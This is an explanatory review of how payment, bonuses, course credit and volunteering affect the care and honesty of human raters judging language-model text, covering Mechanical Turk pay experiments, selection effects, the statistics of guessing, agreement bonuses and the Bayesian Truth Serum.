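# How payment, course credit and volunteering affect crowdsourced ratings of generated text

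## How people are recruited and paid to judge generated text

In human evaluation of generated text, people called raters judge what a language model (a program that writes text in response to a prompt) has produced. Researchers and companies depend on it because automatic measures match people's sense of quality poorly, especially for open-ended writing. Some raters are paid through online marketplaces, some earn credit towards a university course, and some volunteer. The reward may affect how carefully and truthfully they judge, but this is hard to check, mostly because different rewards tend to attract different people.

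### What raters do with a text

Raters most often score a generated text, such as a summary or a story, for fluency, coherence or some other property on a Likert scale, a short run of numbers from worst to best. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, reports a count in which 82 of 147 studies used such scales. *Text Generation* (2024), a later review, also lists them as the most used method.

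Scales have critics, who say that raters find them unintuitive and agree poorly when using them, and many evaluations ask for a choice instead. The rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better. The procedure in *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model for business use, combines the two. Raters score each answer from 1 (flawed) to 5 (perfect), then say which they prefer and whether by a little or a lot. The developers shuffle the order so that neither model gains from coming first, and compute a win rate in which a tie counts as half a win:

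win rate = (wins + 0.5 × ties) / (wins + ties + losses)

A model exactly as good as its rival lands at 50%.

In a Turing test, the rater judges whether a person or a machine wrote the text, and the researcher knows the correct answer. Scores and preferences usually have no correct answer, and even the question can be ambiguous. Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, distinguish preference from quality with the example of a reader who dislikes a certain kind of story but still thinks it is a good one. Asked to pick "the better story", that reader could honestly choose for or against it.

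Some of these judgements appear in papers or on leaderboards as evidence that one model writes better than another. Developers use others to train models, collecting large numbers of preference labels, each of which records which of two model answers a rater chose. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they first fit a reward model to predict people's choices, then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. Direct preference optimization trains the language model on the labels without a separate reward model. With either method, careless labels can affect the model's behaviour.

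### Where the raters come from

For years the default source of raters was Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace that opened in 2005. Researchers and firms broke their work into small jobs, and crowdworkers (people who take paid tasks through an online platform) picked the ones they wanted, often for a few cents each. Amazon put the workforce at more than 500,000 people in 190 countries. Employers could refuse to pay for bad work, and each refusal lowered the worker's approval rate, which later employers could use to screen workers. *Style Over Substance* (2023), a study of how people judge model answers, admitted only workers with more than 5,000 completed assignments and a success rate of at least 99%.

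Filtering accounts by rejection rate is less effective than it looks. *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* points out that an account that produces junk can keep a low rejection rate, because universities generally expect researchers to pay everyone who finishes a study, however badly. Amazon set September 30, 2026 as the permanent closing date for Mechanical Turk, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026). Much of the experimental evidence on pay therefore describes a labour market that no longer exists.

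Prolific, a rival platform that caters largely to researchers, sets a minimum rate of pay. *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance* (2025) gives the minimum as £6 an hour and the recommended rate as £9. A university subject pool, by contrast, is a standing list of students, often from psychology courses, who sign up for studies in return for course credit.

Companies that train models also employ full-time annotators and ask their own customers to judge text. ChatGPT occasionally shows users two answers and asks them to choose one. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) observe that these users know their own questions better than any hired annotator could, but have no incentive or obligation to choose carefully.

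### Forms of compensation

| Form | What the rater receives | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pay | An agreed sum | Finishing the task |
| Piece rate | A sum for each item | The number of items |
| Performance bonus | Extra pay | Matching known correct answers or meeting a quality threshold |
| Agreement bonus | Extra pay | Giving the same answer as other raters |
| Course credit | Credit for research participation | Taking part |
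| Extra credit | Marks added to the grade in a particular course | Taking part |
| Volunteering without feedback | No money, credit or result | Nothing |
| Volunteering with feedback | The right answer, a score or some entertainment | Taking part, though a score also reflects accuracy |

Neither fixed pay nor piece rates depend on how good the judgements are, and under both, a rater who hurries earns more per hour. Piece rates also give raters a reason to take on more items. Some researchers set the amount by timing the work. For *A Universal Avoidance Method for Diverse Multi-branch Generation* (2026), the researchers rated texts themselves for six hours, then offered five students $0.50 per example so that the pay would reach at least the minimum wage. *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2021) paid summary raters $5 for a block of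 about 20 minutes, or $15 an hour.

Many projects combine several forms of recruitment and payment. The freelancers who compared story continuations for *RankGen* (2022) first took a paid screening test with a pass mark of 80%. They then earned $1 a pair, plus a $10 bonus for completing a hundred pairs, regardless of accuracy. Two volunteers also rated pairs.

*Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 crowdsourced studies of people making decisions with AI help, a related field that uses the same pool of workers. Of these, 83 offered base pay, 52 offered bonuses and 47 offered both, while eight gave no information about incentives. Most bonuses rewarded performance, but the rules varied. One study paid $5 on top of $1 to anyone whose accuracy passed 65%; another paid five cents for each correctly labelled review; a third added five cents for a correct prediction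 and deducted two for a wrong one. A few bonuses depended on luck. In one study the researchers promised $2 to at least the most thorough half of the participants and then quietly paid everyone, though only the payment people expect can affect how they do the task.

A performance bonus requires a way to measure performance, but a question such as which of two poems is better has no known correct answer. One solution is to hide golden questions, ordinary-looking items with known answers, among the real ones. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) treats this as a contract with a base salary and a bonus for passing a test. Another solution is to reward agreement between raters. The Mechanical Turk instructions reproduced in *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) instead used a penalty, warning raters that work with "unusually low agreement with other annotators"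 would be rejected. Like an agreement bonus, this penalty gives raters a reason to think about what other people will answer.

### Quality and honesty

The quality of ratings can mean several things. One is attention, which means that the rater read the material and thought about the question. Researchers usually test for it with attention checks, which are questions that anyone reading carefully will answer correctly. Some researchers try to enforce attention. *Style Over Substance* required raters to wait 20 seconds before submitting an answer.

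Accuracy means matching a correct answer, so it applies to a Turing test or a search for factual errors but hardly at all to matters of taste. Consistency includes self-consistency, which is how closely a rater's second judgement of an item matches the first, and inter-rater agreement, which is how often different raters give the same answer, usually corrected for matches expected by chance.

A rater who gives every text a 4 is perfectly self-consistent but may not have read any of them. Careful raters also often disagree with each other. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that in MultiPref, a collection of 10,461 comparisons between model answers, two screened experts judging the same pair disagreed 50.1% of the time. Inattention probably doesn't explain all of that disagreement.

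Honest raters report what they believe. Behavioural researchers consulted for *Data quality of platforms and panels for online behavioral research* (2021) named honesty as a critical aspect of data quality, along with attention, comprehension and reliability. Comprehension belongs on that list because an attentive, honest rater can still misread the instructions.

Suppose a crowdworker is paid a bonus for agreeing with other raters. The crowdworker reads two answers closely and prefers the blunt one, but chooses the polished one to earn the bonus, expecting most people to like it. This rating is careful but insincere. A student who reads only the opening lines of two answers, chooses the one they truly prefer and misses a glaring error in its last paragraph is sincere but careless. The student may well fail an attention check, but the crowdworker will pass every time, so higher scores on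 attention checks don't show that a reward has made raters more honest.

### Incentive effects and selection effects

An incentive effect is a change that a reward causes in how the same kind of person behaves. A selection effect is a difference that arises because different rewards attract different people. Comparisons between recruitment pools mix the two effects.

Take an invented case in which crowdworkers on fixed pay pass 90% of attention checks and students on course credit pass 75%. The gap of 15 points is the sum of two differences:

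(crowdworkers on pay − crowdworkers on credit) + (crowdworkers on credit − students on credit)

The difference between paid crowdworkers and crowdworkers on course credit is the incentive effect, since the people stay the same and only the reward changes. The difference between crowdworkers on credit and students on credit is the selection effect. The comparison cannot separate the two effects because it includes no crowdworkers on credit. If they would have passed 90% of the checks, as paid crowdworkers did, pay had no effect. If they would have passed 75%, as students did, pay explains the whole difference. The observed figures are the same in both cases. The missing pass rate would be hard to measure because most crowdworkers have no course in which to earn credit.

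Participant pools differ greatly in age and income. Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023), in *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, paid participants on Mechanical Turk and Prolific $0.96 and gave students course credit for the same survey. The mean age was 39 on Mechanical Turk, 37 on Prolific and 19 among the students. About 36% of the students reported a family income above $150,000, compared with 2% of the Mechanical Turk sample. Douglas and colleagues note that participants chose their own platforms, so assignment to the groups was not random.

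Researchers can separate the effect of a reward from differences between the people it attracts by recruiting everyone from one pool on the same terms, then randomly assigning the rewards. With enough people, the groups will be alike on average in age, income, conscientiousness and even traits nobody thought to measure, so a difference in their behaviour estimates the effect of the incentive.

The order of those steps matters because crowdworkers choose their own tasks, and Paolacci and Chandler (2014) report in *Inside the Turk* that better-paid tasks attract them more. A researcher who posts the same job twice at different prices may therefore recruit two different groups from one platform. Selection can also arise later if raters who learn that they are in the low-paid group quit more often.

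A clean experiment estimates only how particular rewards affect a particular pool of raters. Someone deciding whether to hire crowdworkers or recruit students needs to know the whole difference between the two groups' ratings, including any due to who signs up, so a comparison of the pools is the right evidence for that decision.

### What guessing does to a result

Suppose that a share p of careful raters prefer model A to model B. Only a share t of the raters judge with care, and the rest toss a coin. Model A's observed share of the votes is then

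t × p + (1 − t) × 0.5 = 0.5 + t(p − 0.5)

Cai and Li use the same formula for a single user, where t is that user's attentiveness, from 0 (choosing by coin toss) to 1 (full care). If p is 0.70 and t is 0.8, the observed share is 0.66, so Model A's margin above an even split shrinks from 20 points to 16.

A smaller lead takes more ratings to detect. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives the approximation n ≈ 2.63/δ², where δ is the distance from an even split and n is the number of ratings needed for a 90% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level. If a share t of ratings are careful and the rest are guesses, δ is multiplied by t and n by 1/t². With t at 0.8, about 1.56 times as many ratings are needed. The requirement rises from 66 to 103 when 70% of careful ratings favor one option, and from about 731 to about 1,140 when 56% do. A reward that turned every guesser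 into a careful rater would therefore save money if it raised the cost per rating by less than 56%.

Researchers cannot tell from the vote share alone how much raters guessed. In an example from Cai and Li, a true preference of 60% with full attention produces the same votes as a unanimous preference with attentiveness t of 0.2. Researchers therefore need another source of information about t, such as golden questions. With a good estimate of t, they can undo the shrinkage in the average, but they cannot recover the lost precision.

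Raters who guess at random between two models pull the result towards 50%, which makes real differences look like ties. If careful raters favour model A, the expected result still favours model A however many others guess, although a small sample may come out the other way by chance. In a Turing test where half the texts are human, raters would also get 50% correct if the imitation were perfect, so guessing makes the machine look more convincing than it is.

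This protection applies only when careless raters answer at random. Suppose 55% of careful raters prefer model A, but 30% of all raters skim and choose the longer answer, which comes from model B 70% of the time. Model A's expected share is 0.7 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.30, or 47.5%, so it would lose even though most careful raters prefer it. Raters who read every word but answer insincerely can also reverse a result if their answers favor one model.

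## Experiments with higher pay and performance bonuses on Mechanical Turk

On Mechanical Turk, researchers could cheaply vary the pay for a task while keeping everything else the same. In the main experiments, workers sorted photographs, looked for typos or compared pictures. None of them rated generated text, so the results apply to raters only as far as those tasks resemble rating.

### More pay, more work

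Winter Mason and Duncan Watts, then at Yahoo Research, published the best-known of these experiments in 2009 as *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*. In their first task, workers sorted jumbled traffic-camera photographs, taken two seconds apart, into the order they were taken, which was hard when traffic was slow. According to The Pennsylvania Gazette's report on a lecture by Watts, the researchers assigned each worker to one of three pay grades and a level of difficulty without telling them.

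People did steadily more work as their pay rose, but their accuracy did not improve. Watts says in a Scientific American interview, *Online Social Science*, that higher pay "does not improve quality of their performance at all".

Accounts of the experiment differ on what the money was for. The Pennsylvania Gazette describes a bonus for accuracy. Yin, Chen and Sun (2013), in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, describe a fixed reward for each completed item, with workers free to do more. Their account is probably more reliable, since they cite the paper and the magazine relied on a talk. It also makes the result less surprising, since a piece rate doesn't reward workers for taking more care with each item.

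A dataset's average quality can fall when less accurate workers do more of the work, even if nobody becomes less careful. Suppose one worker is right 90% of the time and another 60%. If each sorts ten sets of photographs, 75% of the answers are correct. If better pay leads the weaker worker to sort thirty sets, the figure falls to 67.5%. Watts reported something similar in the lecture, saying that people who were already doing badly responded to the money by handing in more mediocre work.

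In the second task, a word search, some workers earned a piece rate for each word they found, while others had a quota and earned money only for each puzzle they completed. The quota produced better work for less money. Workers on a piece rate can earn money from the easy words and skip the hard ones, which a quota prevents.

This result is difficult to apply to ratings. A worker can only finish a word search by doing it well, but a rater can fill a quota of fifty pairs of answers by clicking through them without reading. A quota for ratings would therefore need a separate test of quality.

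Mason and Watts suggested that when neither enjoyment nor social rewards will motivate people, employers may do best to pay as little as possible, provided the crowd is large enough to make up for the lost volume of work (quoted in *Related Academic Work 7*, a blog post about the paper). This advice is sound only if low pay doesn't reduce quality, and later experiments cast doubt on that assumption.

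### Giving the work a purpose

In *An Assessment of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation on Task Performance* (2011), Rogstadius, Kostakos and colleagues varied the pay for a Mechanical Turk task and described it to some workers as a way of helping others. Higher pay again brought in more work without making it more accurate. The appeal to purpose did improve quality, and the two motives reinforced each other. Psychologists had often warned of the opposite effect, called crowding out, in which payment weakens a person's own interest in doing something well.

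In *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, Chandler and Kapelner (2012) had about 2,500 workers label medical images. They told some workers that the labels would help researchers study tumours, gave others no context, and told a third group that their labels would be thrown away. Describing the medical purpose led workers to label more images but did not significantly improve quality. Workers did worse work when told that their labels would be thrown away.

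Telling workers what a task is for is therefore no more certain to improve quality than raising their pay. But Chandler and Kapelner's result suggests that people stop taking care when they think nobody will use their answers. A rater scoring stories for an unnamed project is closer to the group given no context than to the group helping with tumour research. A developer could easily explain what the scores are for.

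### What workers think is fair

Mason and Watts explained their result by anchoring, the tendency to rely heavily on the first number one sees when making a later judgement. In a survey after the task, workers named a fair price above what they had received, and better-paid workers named higher prices. Higher pay seems to have raised workers' idea of what the job was worth, so those who received it felt no better treated or more motivated than those on lower pay.

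Yin and colleagues reasoned that if workers take the first payment as their standard, a change in pay should affect them even though the level of pay does not. They had each worker do two rounds of the same kind of task, either clicking alternating buttons as often as possible in three minutes or finding five differences between two pictures. Each round paid 1 cent, plus a bonus of 4, 8, 16 or 32 cents for making more than 400 clicks or finding all five differences. In the second round, the bonus stayed the same for some workers and rose or fell for others.

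Among workers whose bonus stayed the same, those offered 32 cents did no better than those offered 4, but changing the bonus did affect performance. Workers whose bonus rose from 4 cents to 32 improved between rounds by 49 more clicks and 0.3 more spotted differences than workers who stayed at 4. Workers whose bonus was cut from 32 cents to 4 fell behind those who stayed at 32 by 64 clicks and 0.76 spotted differences. In a regression on all the workers, the size of the second bonus had no detectable effect once the researchers accounted for the change in bonus.

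These results apply to workers who noticed the change, because Yin and colleagues excluded the roughly one fifth of participants who could not say afterwards whether the bonus had gone up, gone down or stayed the same. The experiment also cannot show whether a bonus is better than none, because it had no group without one, and even the smallest bonus was four times the base pay.

Workers responded more to the changes when clicking buttons, a task that has almost nothing in common with judging text. Still, a developer who cuts raters' bonuses halfway through a project should expect some to take less care afterwards, even if the new rate would have satisfied raters who had never been offered the old one.

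### When a bonus improves the work

In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), Ho, Suri and colleagues tried to explain why some experiments had found benefits from bonuses and others had not. For their main task, they took articles of 500 to 700 words and inserted 20 common spelling errors into each. Workers listed the line number, the misspelling and the correction for every error they found.

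All workers saw the same preview and the same offer of 50 cents. The researchers randomly assigned the payment schemes only after they had accepted the job, so a better offer could not attract a different kind of person. About equal numbers finished under each scheme.

A third of the 1,000 workers heard nothing about a bonus. Another third received an extra dollar whatever they did. The rest could earn the dollar by finding 75% of the typos that other workers found. Half the workers in each third were also explicitly promised the basic 50 cents if they found a single typo.

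Among workers who were not promised basic pay, those given a $1 bonus unconditionally and those who had to earn it both found 1.3 more typos on average than those with no bonus. The conditional scheme was cheaper, at an average of $0.97 per worker against $1.50. Promising basic pay reduced the number of typos found by 1.5 among workers with no bonus and by 1.3 among those with the unconditional bonus.

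The gain from the unconditional dollar contradicts Mason and Watts. One possible explanation was gratitude, since the dollar came as a surprise. Ho and colleagues tested this with a second task, in which workers judged whether the images in each of 20 pairs were identical. They first paid people 5 cents to join a notification list, then randomly assigned 800 of them to four versions of the job, each visible only to its own group. One version paid 50 cents, one paid $1.50, one paid 50 cents plus a surprise dollar announced later, and one paid 50 cents plus a dollar for getting 80% of the pairs right.

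Workers paid $1.50 gave more correct answers than workers paid 50 cents, whether or not the extra dollar was a surprise. This is evidence against gratitude as the explanation. Workers who had to earn the extra dollar did best, so making the dollar conditional on performance improved the work beyond the effect of higher pay, which it had not done in the proofreading task.

The size of the bonus mattered more than the exact target. In further proofreading experiments, a 5-cent bonus had little or no effect, and each additional dollar of bonus was associated with about 1.4 more typos found. With a $1 bonus, workers found 1.2 more typos than with no bonus when the target was 75% of the typos other workers found, and 1.1 more when it was 25%, though the second gain was not statistically significant at the usual level. A target of 100% produced no clear improvement, perhaps because some workers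 gave up.

The wording of the target also affected how many typos workers found. Each article had 20 typos, so "25% of the typos found by other workers" meant five at most. Yet workers with that target found 1.9 more typos than workers whose target was five. They did not know how many typos there were, so they may have aimed high to be safe. This uncertainty is useful in a bonus scheme as long as the target still looks reachable.

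Ho and colleagues think the size of the bonus explains some of the earlier disagreement. Shaw, Horton and Chen found little benefit from bonuses in 2011, but they offered only 3 cents on top of 30. Yin and colleagues compared bonuses that were all large for the job, and increasing an already large bonus adds little.

### Effort-responsive tasks

In two other tasks, however, the bonus made no significant difference to overall accuracy. In one, workers transcribed two images of handwriting and earned a dollar for getting 90% of the words right in one of them, without knowing which. In the other, they transcribed ten five-second recordings of speakers with heavy accents, and the target was 80%, 85% or 90% of the words.

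| Task in Ho and colleagues | Workers | Quality when workers spent longer | Effect of a $1 performance bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | 1,000 in the first experiment | 0.42 more typos found per minute | 1.3 more typos found |
| Comparing images | 800 invited | 0.17 more correct answers per minute | More correct answers than under any other scheme |
| Handwriting | 220 | No significant relationship | None overall; 93.5% against 92.3% on the harder image, just short of significance |
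| Accented speech | 400 | No significant relationship | None at any of the three targets |

Ho and colleagues call a task effort-responsive if people can do it better by trying harder. In a review of 74 papers, Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth had likewise concluded that performance-based rewards in laboratory experiments tend to help where effort does. Proofreading fits this description because someone who reads an article a second time will probably find another typo. Workers on fixed pay already got 95.2% of the words right in the handwriting task, which left little room for improvement. They got only 75.4% right in the recordings, which left much more room, but a listener who cannot understand an accent may gain nothing from listening again.

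Ho and colleagues suggest that, before offering a bonus, employers run a small batch at fixed pay and plot the time each worker spends against the quality of the work. If slower workers do no better, a bonus probably won't help.

This test can mislead, because slower workers may also be more careful in other ways, so an extra minute might help hurried workers less than the plot suggests. Time is also an imperfect measure of effort, since workers spend some of it in other browser tabs. A pilot that assigned minimum reading times at random would give better evidence. The general rule also rests on only four tasks, two that responded and two that did not, and those tasks differed in many other ways.

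### What workers believe about being paid

Standard economic models of incentives have trouble explaining why workers found fewer typos once they were sure of their 50 cents. In such a model, people weigh their pay against the effort it takes. If the pay is certain, it has no influence on how hard they work. Ho and colleagues added one thing, which is the worker's own guess about how good the work has to be. A worker chooses the quality q that maximizes

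U(q) = p × Pr(base | q) + b × Pr(bonus | q) − c(q)

Here p is the base pay and b is the bonus. The two probabilities are the worker's estimates of the chance of receiving each payment for work of quality q, and c(q) is the cost of producing that work, which can be negative if the worker enjoys the task. Because employers on Mechanical Turk could reject work, a worker might think careful work was safer even when the offer looked like fixed pay.

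For a worker choosing between careless and careful work, care is worthwhile when

extra cost of care < p × (rise in chance of base pay) + b × (rise in chance of bonus)

Suppose a worker thinks that being careful would raise the chance of acceptance from 80% to 95%, and would need 20 cents to make the extra effort worthwhile. With base pay of 50 cents, being careful raises expected pay by 7.5 cents, so the worker is careless. With base pay of $1.50, it raises expected pay by 22.5 cents, so the worker is careful. If the 50 cents is paid whether or not the work is accepted, being careful doesn't raise expected pay at all.

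If the task adds a performance bonus to the uncertain 50 cents, and care raises the chance of earning the bonus from 20% to 70%, a dollar bonus brings the total expected gain from care to 57.5 cents. A 5-cent bonus brings it to only 10 cents, which is too little to make care worthwhile. These numbers are invented, but they reproduce the pattern of the proofreading results. The same reasoning fits the accented recordings. If trying harder does not improve the transcript, it does not raise the chance of the bonus, so even a large bonus gives workers no reason to try harder.

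The model could also help reconcile Ho and colleagues' findings with Mason and Watts's. Ho and colleagues suggest that some earlier tasks were so easy that people did well even for low pay, and that the instructions in others told workers what was acceptable. Ho and colleagues' workers could also do a given job only once, whereas Mason and Watts's could always move on to another item, and higher pay per item made the next one more tempting. Raters paid by the item are in the same position as Mason and Watts's workers.

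Raters probably worry less than proofreaders about having their work rejected, because an employer can identify a missed typo but has little basis for rejecting a preference between poems. University researchers also usually pay everyone who finishes. If so, a higher flat rate would attract and retain raters but give them little reason to read more closely.

### Pay in different countries

The same pay may also affect people differently depending on their alternatives. *The Relationship Between Motivation, Monetary Compensation, and Data Quality* (Litman, Robinson and Rosenzweig, 2015) compared Mechanical Turk workers in the United States and India. Higher pay was associated with better data in India but made no difference to data quality in the United States.

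The researchers measured quality by consistency. CloudResearch's *After the Bot Scare* describes a personality questionnaire that includes pairs of opposite statements, such as "tends to be organized" and "tends to be disorganized". A person who agrees with both is probably not reading. Answering this questionnaire is more like rating generated text than sorting photographs is, because the questions ask for opinions and have no correct answers. But the consistency check detects only gross carelessness. A rater could pass it and still miss the difference between a good summary and a mediocre one.

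The effect of pay itself can be judged only by comparing pay rates within each country. A dollar buys more in India, which might explain why workers there responded more strongly to higher pay. Alternatively, American workers may have been attentive enough at the lowest rate that they had little room to improve.

Other studies of pay have found results that are just as mixed. In *You Get What You Pay For*, Robertson and Yoon tested several pay schemes for the kind of survey that legal scholars run on Mechanical Turk, and found that both the amount and the structure of pay substantially affected effort and attention. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, describes an experiment on labelling disaster information in which higher pay sometimes lowered accuracy.

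The population of workers has also changed since most of these experiments. Kay (2025), in *Why you shouldn't trust data collected on MTurk*, gave 27 pairs of contradictory statements to people on Mechanical Turk and two other platforms, Prolific and Connect, and the Mechanical Turk data were worse than the data from the other two. An incentive that made little difference to conscientious workers in 2009 might have more effect, or none, on people who do not read the questions.

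### Clear rules compared with a bonus

Money spent on better pay could instead go to other ways of improving the work. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen, 2024) compared a bonus with better instructions among 307 people on Prolific. Each person labelled 100 photographs of building entrances as barrier-free or not. One group received specific rules: no steps, a doorstep of at most 2 centimetres, and a handrail on any ramp. A second group received a less complete version. The third received only the general standard, that a wheelchair user must be able to get in without another person's help.

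Half the annotators could also earn a £3 bonus if they got at least eight out of ten randomly chosen answers right. A person who labels 78 of the 100 images correctly would earn it roughly 60% of the time, and one who labels 85 correctly would earn it roughly 80% of the time, so the seven extra correct labels would add about 60 pence to the bonus on average.

Accuracy was 85.6% with the full rules, 76.8% with the incomplete rules and 74.9% with the general standard, so the full rules raised accuracy by 14% relative to the standard. Accuracy was 80.1% with the bonus and 78.2% without it. Laux and colleagues call this a gain of 3%, though the rounded averages give 2.4%. The regression coefficients, 0.13 for rules and 0.02 for the bonus, fit these relative gains if the outcome is the logarithm of accuracy, as the size of the constant implies.

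Annotators with both the rules and the bonus did best, at 86.7%. The main text uses this figure throughout, but the abstract gives 87.5%. The regression table lists no group averages, so it can't be used to check which is right.

People with the bonus spent 27% longer on each image (3.14 seconds against 2.47), evidently because they were trying harder, but the extra time improved accuracy only a little. The bonus made a significant difference only among people with the full rules, which suggests that effort is of limited use to people who do not know what the employer wants. However, a significant result in one group and an insignificant one in another do not establish that the bonus worked better in the first.

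The comparison also favours the people who were given the full rules, because one of the researchers used those rules to decide the correct labels. Someone who had seen only the general standard could reasonably have judged a gentle ramp without a handrail to be accessible, and would have been marked wrong. Part of the 14% therefore reflects better knowledge of the researchers' definition, which the other groups could not have learned by working more carefully.

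The size of the bonus relative to normal pay is also unclear. The instructions gave the base rate as £4.50 an hour, or about 35 pence for a task that took less than five minutes on average, but elsewhere Laux and colleagues say they paid £4.50 for the whole study. A £3 bonus is more than eight times the base pay at the hourly rate, but two thirds of it if £4.50 covered the whole study. If annotators believed they were paid the hourly rate, even a very large bonus had little effect.

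Rating generated text often has the same problem as the entrances. "Helpfulness" is a general standard, and two diligent raters may interpret it differently. A checklist would probably bring their scores closer together at less cost than a bonus. It would also replace some of the raters' own opinion with the researcher's, which is fine for detecting factual errors but not for learning what people like.

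### Which ratings of text reward effort

Checking a summary for factual errors is the rating task most like those in which bonuses worked. The rater compares each claim with the source, much as Ho and colleagues' workers compared pairs of images, and is likely to find more errors on a second pass. A developer could insert known errors, as Ho and colleagues inserted typos, and pay raters for finding them. The comparison is weaker if finding the errors requires specialist knowledge. A layperson checking a summary of a medical trial may be more like someone listening to an unfamiliar accent, and hiring a doctor would make more sense than offering a bonus.

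Christopher Harris found in 2011 that bonuses made crowdworkers slower and more accurate at judging the relevance of résumés. Of the tasks in these experiments, this is probably the nearest to rating a model's answers, since the workers read a text and decided how well it met a need. However, Harris could measure how well the workers performed, which is usually not possible for a researcher collecting opinions about stories.

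Fluency may be more like the handwriting task. Most people notice ungrammatical sentences immediately, and current models write few of them, so there is little for a more diligent rater to find.

More effort probably improves ratings of overall liking only up to a point. A rater has to read both answers to the end to judge which is better, so a reward could greatly improve the ratings of someone who would otherwise skim. After one proper reading, another ten minutes may not change the preference, or may replace a genuine first impression with a more laboured one. The pilot that Ho and colleagues recommend is hard to run here because it plots correctness against time, and a preference has no correct answer. Self-consistency is a poor substitute for correctness, since a rater can be perfectly consistent without reading anything.

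## Paying for opinions that cannot be checked

When a rating has no correct answer, an employer can still base pay on how it compares with other raters' answers. Aaron Shaw, John Horton and Daniel Chen tried several versions of this on Mechanical Turk in *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (2011).

### A contest between incentives

In a content-analysis task, workers examined a website and answered questions about its contents. The researchers could check the answers, so the experiment measured accuracy and could give only indirect evidence of honesty.

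Some workers received social or psychological encouragement. The researchers appealed to their trust or team spirit, introduced themselves more personally, reminded workers of norms about good work, warned that someone would review the answers, or scored workers against each other. The financial schemes rewarded accuracy or agreement, punished inaccuracy or disagreement, promised future work, let workers bet on the results, or used the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method for questions with no known answer. The bonuses were only about 3 cents.

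The control group averaged 2.08 correct answers. According to the researchers' summary, quoted in Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011), the Truth Serum and the punishment for disagreement each added almost half a correct answer, an improvement of a little under a quarter. None of the purely social treatments had a significant effect. Some other financial schemes had fairly large estimated effects, but these were no longer significant once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The correction was necessary because, with so many schemes, a few could look successful by luck. For the same reason, the estimated gains from the Truth Serum and the punishment are probably somewhat exaggerated.

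Workers in India did significantly worse than workers in the United States whichever incentive they received. Nationality was not randomly assigned, so the gap may reflect differences in language, familiarity with the kind of website, or who was using Mechanical Turk in each country.

Workers in the Truth Serum group had to give their own answers and predict other people's. The researchers told them that they had no reason to misreport, and that answers more common than people predicted would improve their chance of a bonus. Workers could not have calculated their scores, because the scores depended on answers they had not seen. Gao, Mao and colleagues therefore write in *Trick or Treat* that the experiment used a description of the Truth Serum and did not evaluate the method itself.

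Shaw, Horton and Chen think that both successful schemes worked by tying pay to workers' thoughts about how their peers would respond. This is plausible, but a reward for agreement should prompt the same thoughts, and it did not significantly improve the answers. Perhaps workers think harder when they might lose money than when they might win it. Making predictions also makes workers spend longer on each question, which might improve the answers even without a bonus. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare workers who make predictions for a bonus with workers who make the same predictions without one.

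### When the honest answer pays less

Suppose a rater prefers answer B but expects 70% of other raters to choose A. The developer pays 10 cents for matching another rater picked at random. The rater's expected bonus is

truth: 0.30 × 10 cents = 3 cents

false report: 0.70 × 10 cents = 7 cents

Answering honestly costs this rater 4 cents. Someone willing to pay 5 cents to avoid lying will still choose B, but doubling the bonus raises the cost to 8 cents, and the same person will then lie. A larger agreement bonus can therefore make raters less honest. A fine for disagreement creates the same temptation, since avoiding a 10-cent loss is worth as much as winning 10 cents.

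If all raters know that 70% of people prefer A, and all of them try to earn a bonus for agreeing with other raters, they will all vote for A. A developer who trains a model on those labels will treat a divided public as unanimous. Inter-rater agreement, which many researchers use as a sign of quality, will rise to 100%.

The punishment for disagreement could still improve accuracy in the content-analysis task because the questions were about a website that everyone could see. A worker trying to guess others' answers would usually do well to look for the right one. Even with factual questions, however, this no longer holds when one rater knows more than the rest. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024), a review of more than 25 such schemes, gives the example of someone who recognizes an animal in a photograph as an Iberian lynx. If most people will write "lynx",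 the expert earns more by writing that too. Someone checking a medical summary could likewise lose money by reporting an error that only a doctor would notice.

People tend to overestimate how many others share their opinions, so some raters will answer honestly even when a bonus rewards matching the majority. A rater who prefers B and wrongly believes that most people do too will choose B and expect the bonus. This effect is weakest for raters who know that their taste is unusual.

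### The Bayesian Truth Serum

In 2004 Drazen Prelec published the Bayesian Truth Serum, a way to reward truthful answers to questions of opinion. It pays for answers that are more common than people expected, so a minority opinion can earn more than a majority one.

Each rater chooses an answer and predicts what percentage of raters will choose each option. The researcher then calculates the share who chose each answer and the average prediction for it. Prelec used the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the predictions. For a rater who chose answer k, the score is

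score = log(sₖ / mₖ) + α × Σⱼ sⱼ log(pⱼ / sⱼ)

Here sₖ is the share of raters who chose k, mₖ is the average prediction for k, and pⱼ is this rater's own prediction for answer j. The sum runs over all possible answers, and α is a positive number that sets how much the prediction counts.

Suppose 60% of raters choose A and 40% choose B, but raters predicted, on average, that 30% would choose B. Each rater who chose B earns log(0.4/0.3), or 0.29 with natural logarithms. If the average prediction for A was about 70%, each rater who chose A earns about log(0.6/0.7), or −0.15, even though A won the vote.

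The rest of the score rewards accurate predictions. A rater who predicted exactly 40% for B loses nothing, while one who predicted 30% loses 0.02 if α is 1. This gives raters a reason to predict carefully, which matters because the predictions determine what counts as surprising.

Prelec's argument for honesty assumes that people treat their own tastes as evidence of other people's. A rater who likes B will usually expect more votes for B than a rater who likes A does. The average prediction for B includes the lower guesses of people who like A, so a rater who likes B expects that average to be too low. That rater therefore thinks B is likely to be surprisingly common, which makes it the better choice. The same reasoning applies to a rater who likes A.

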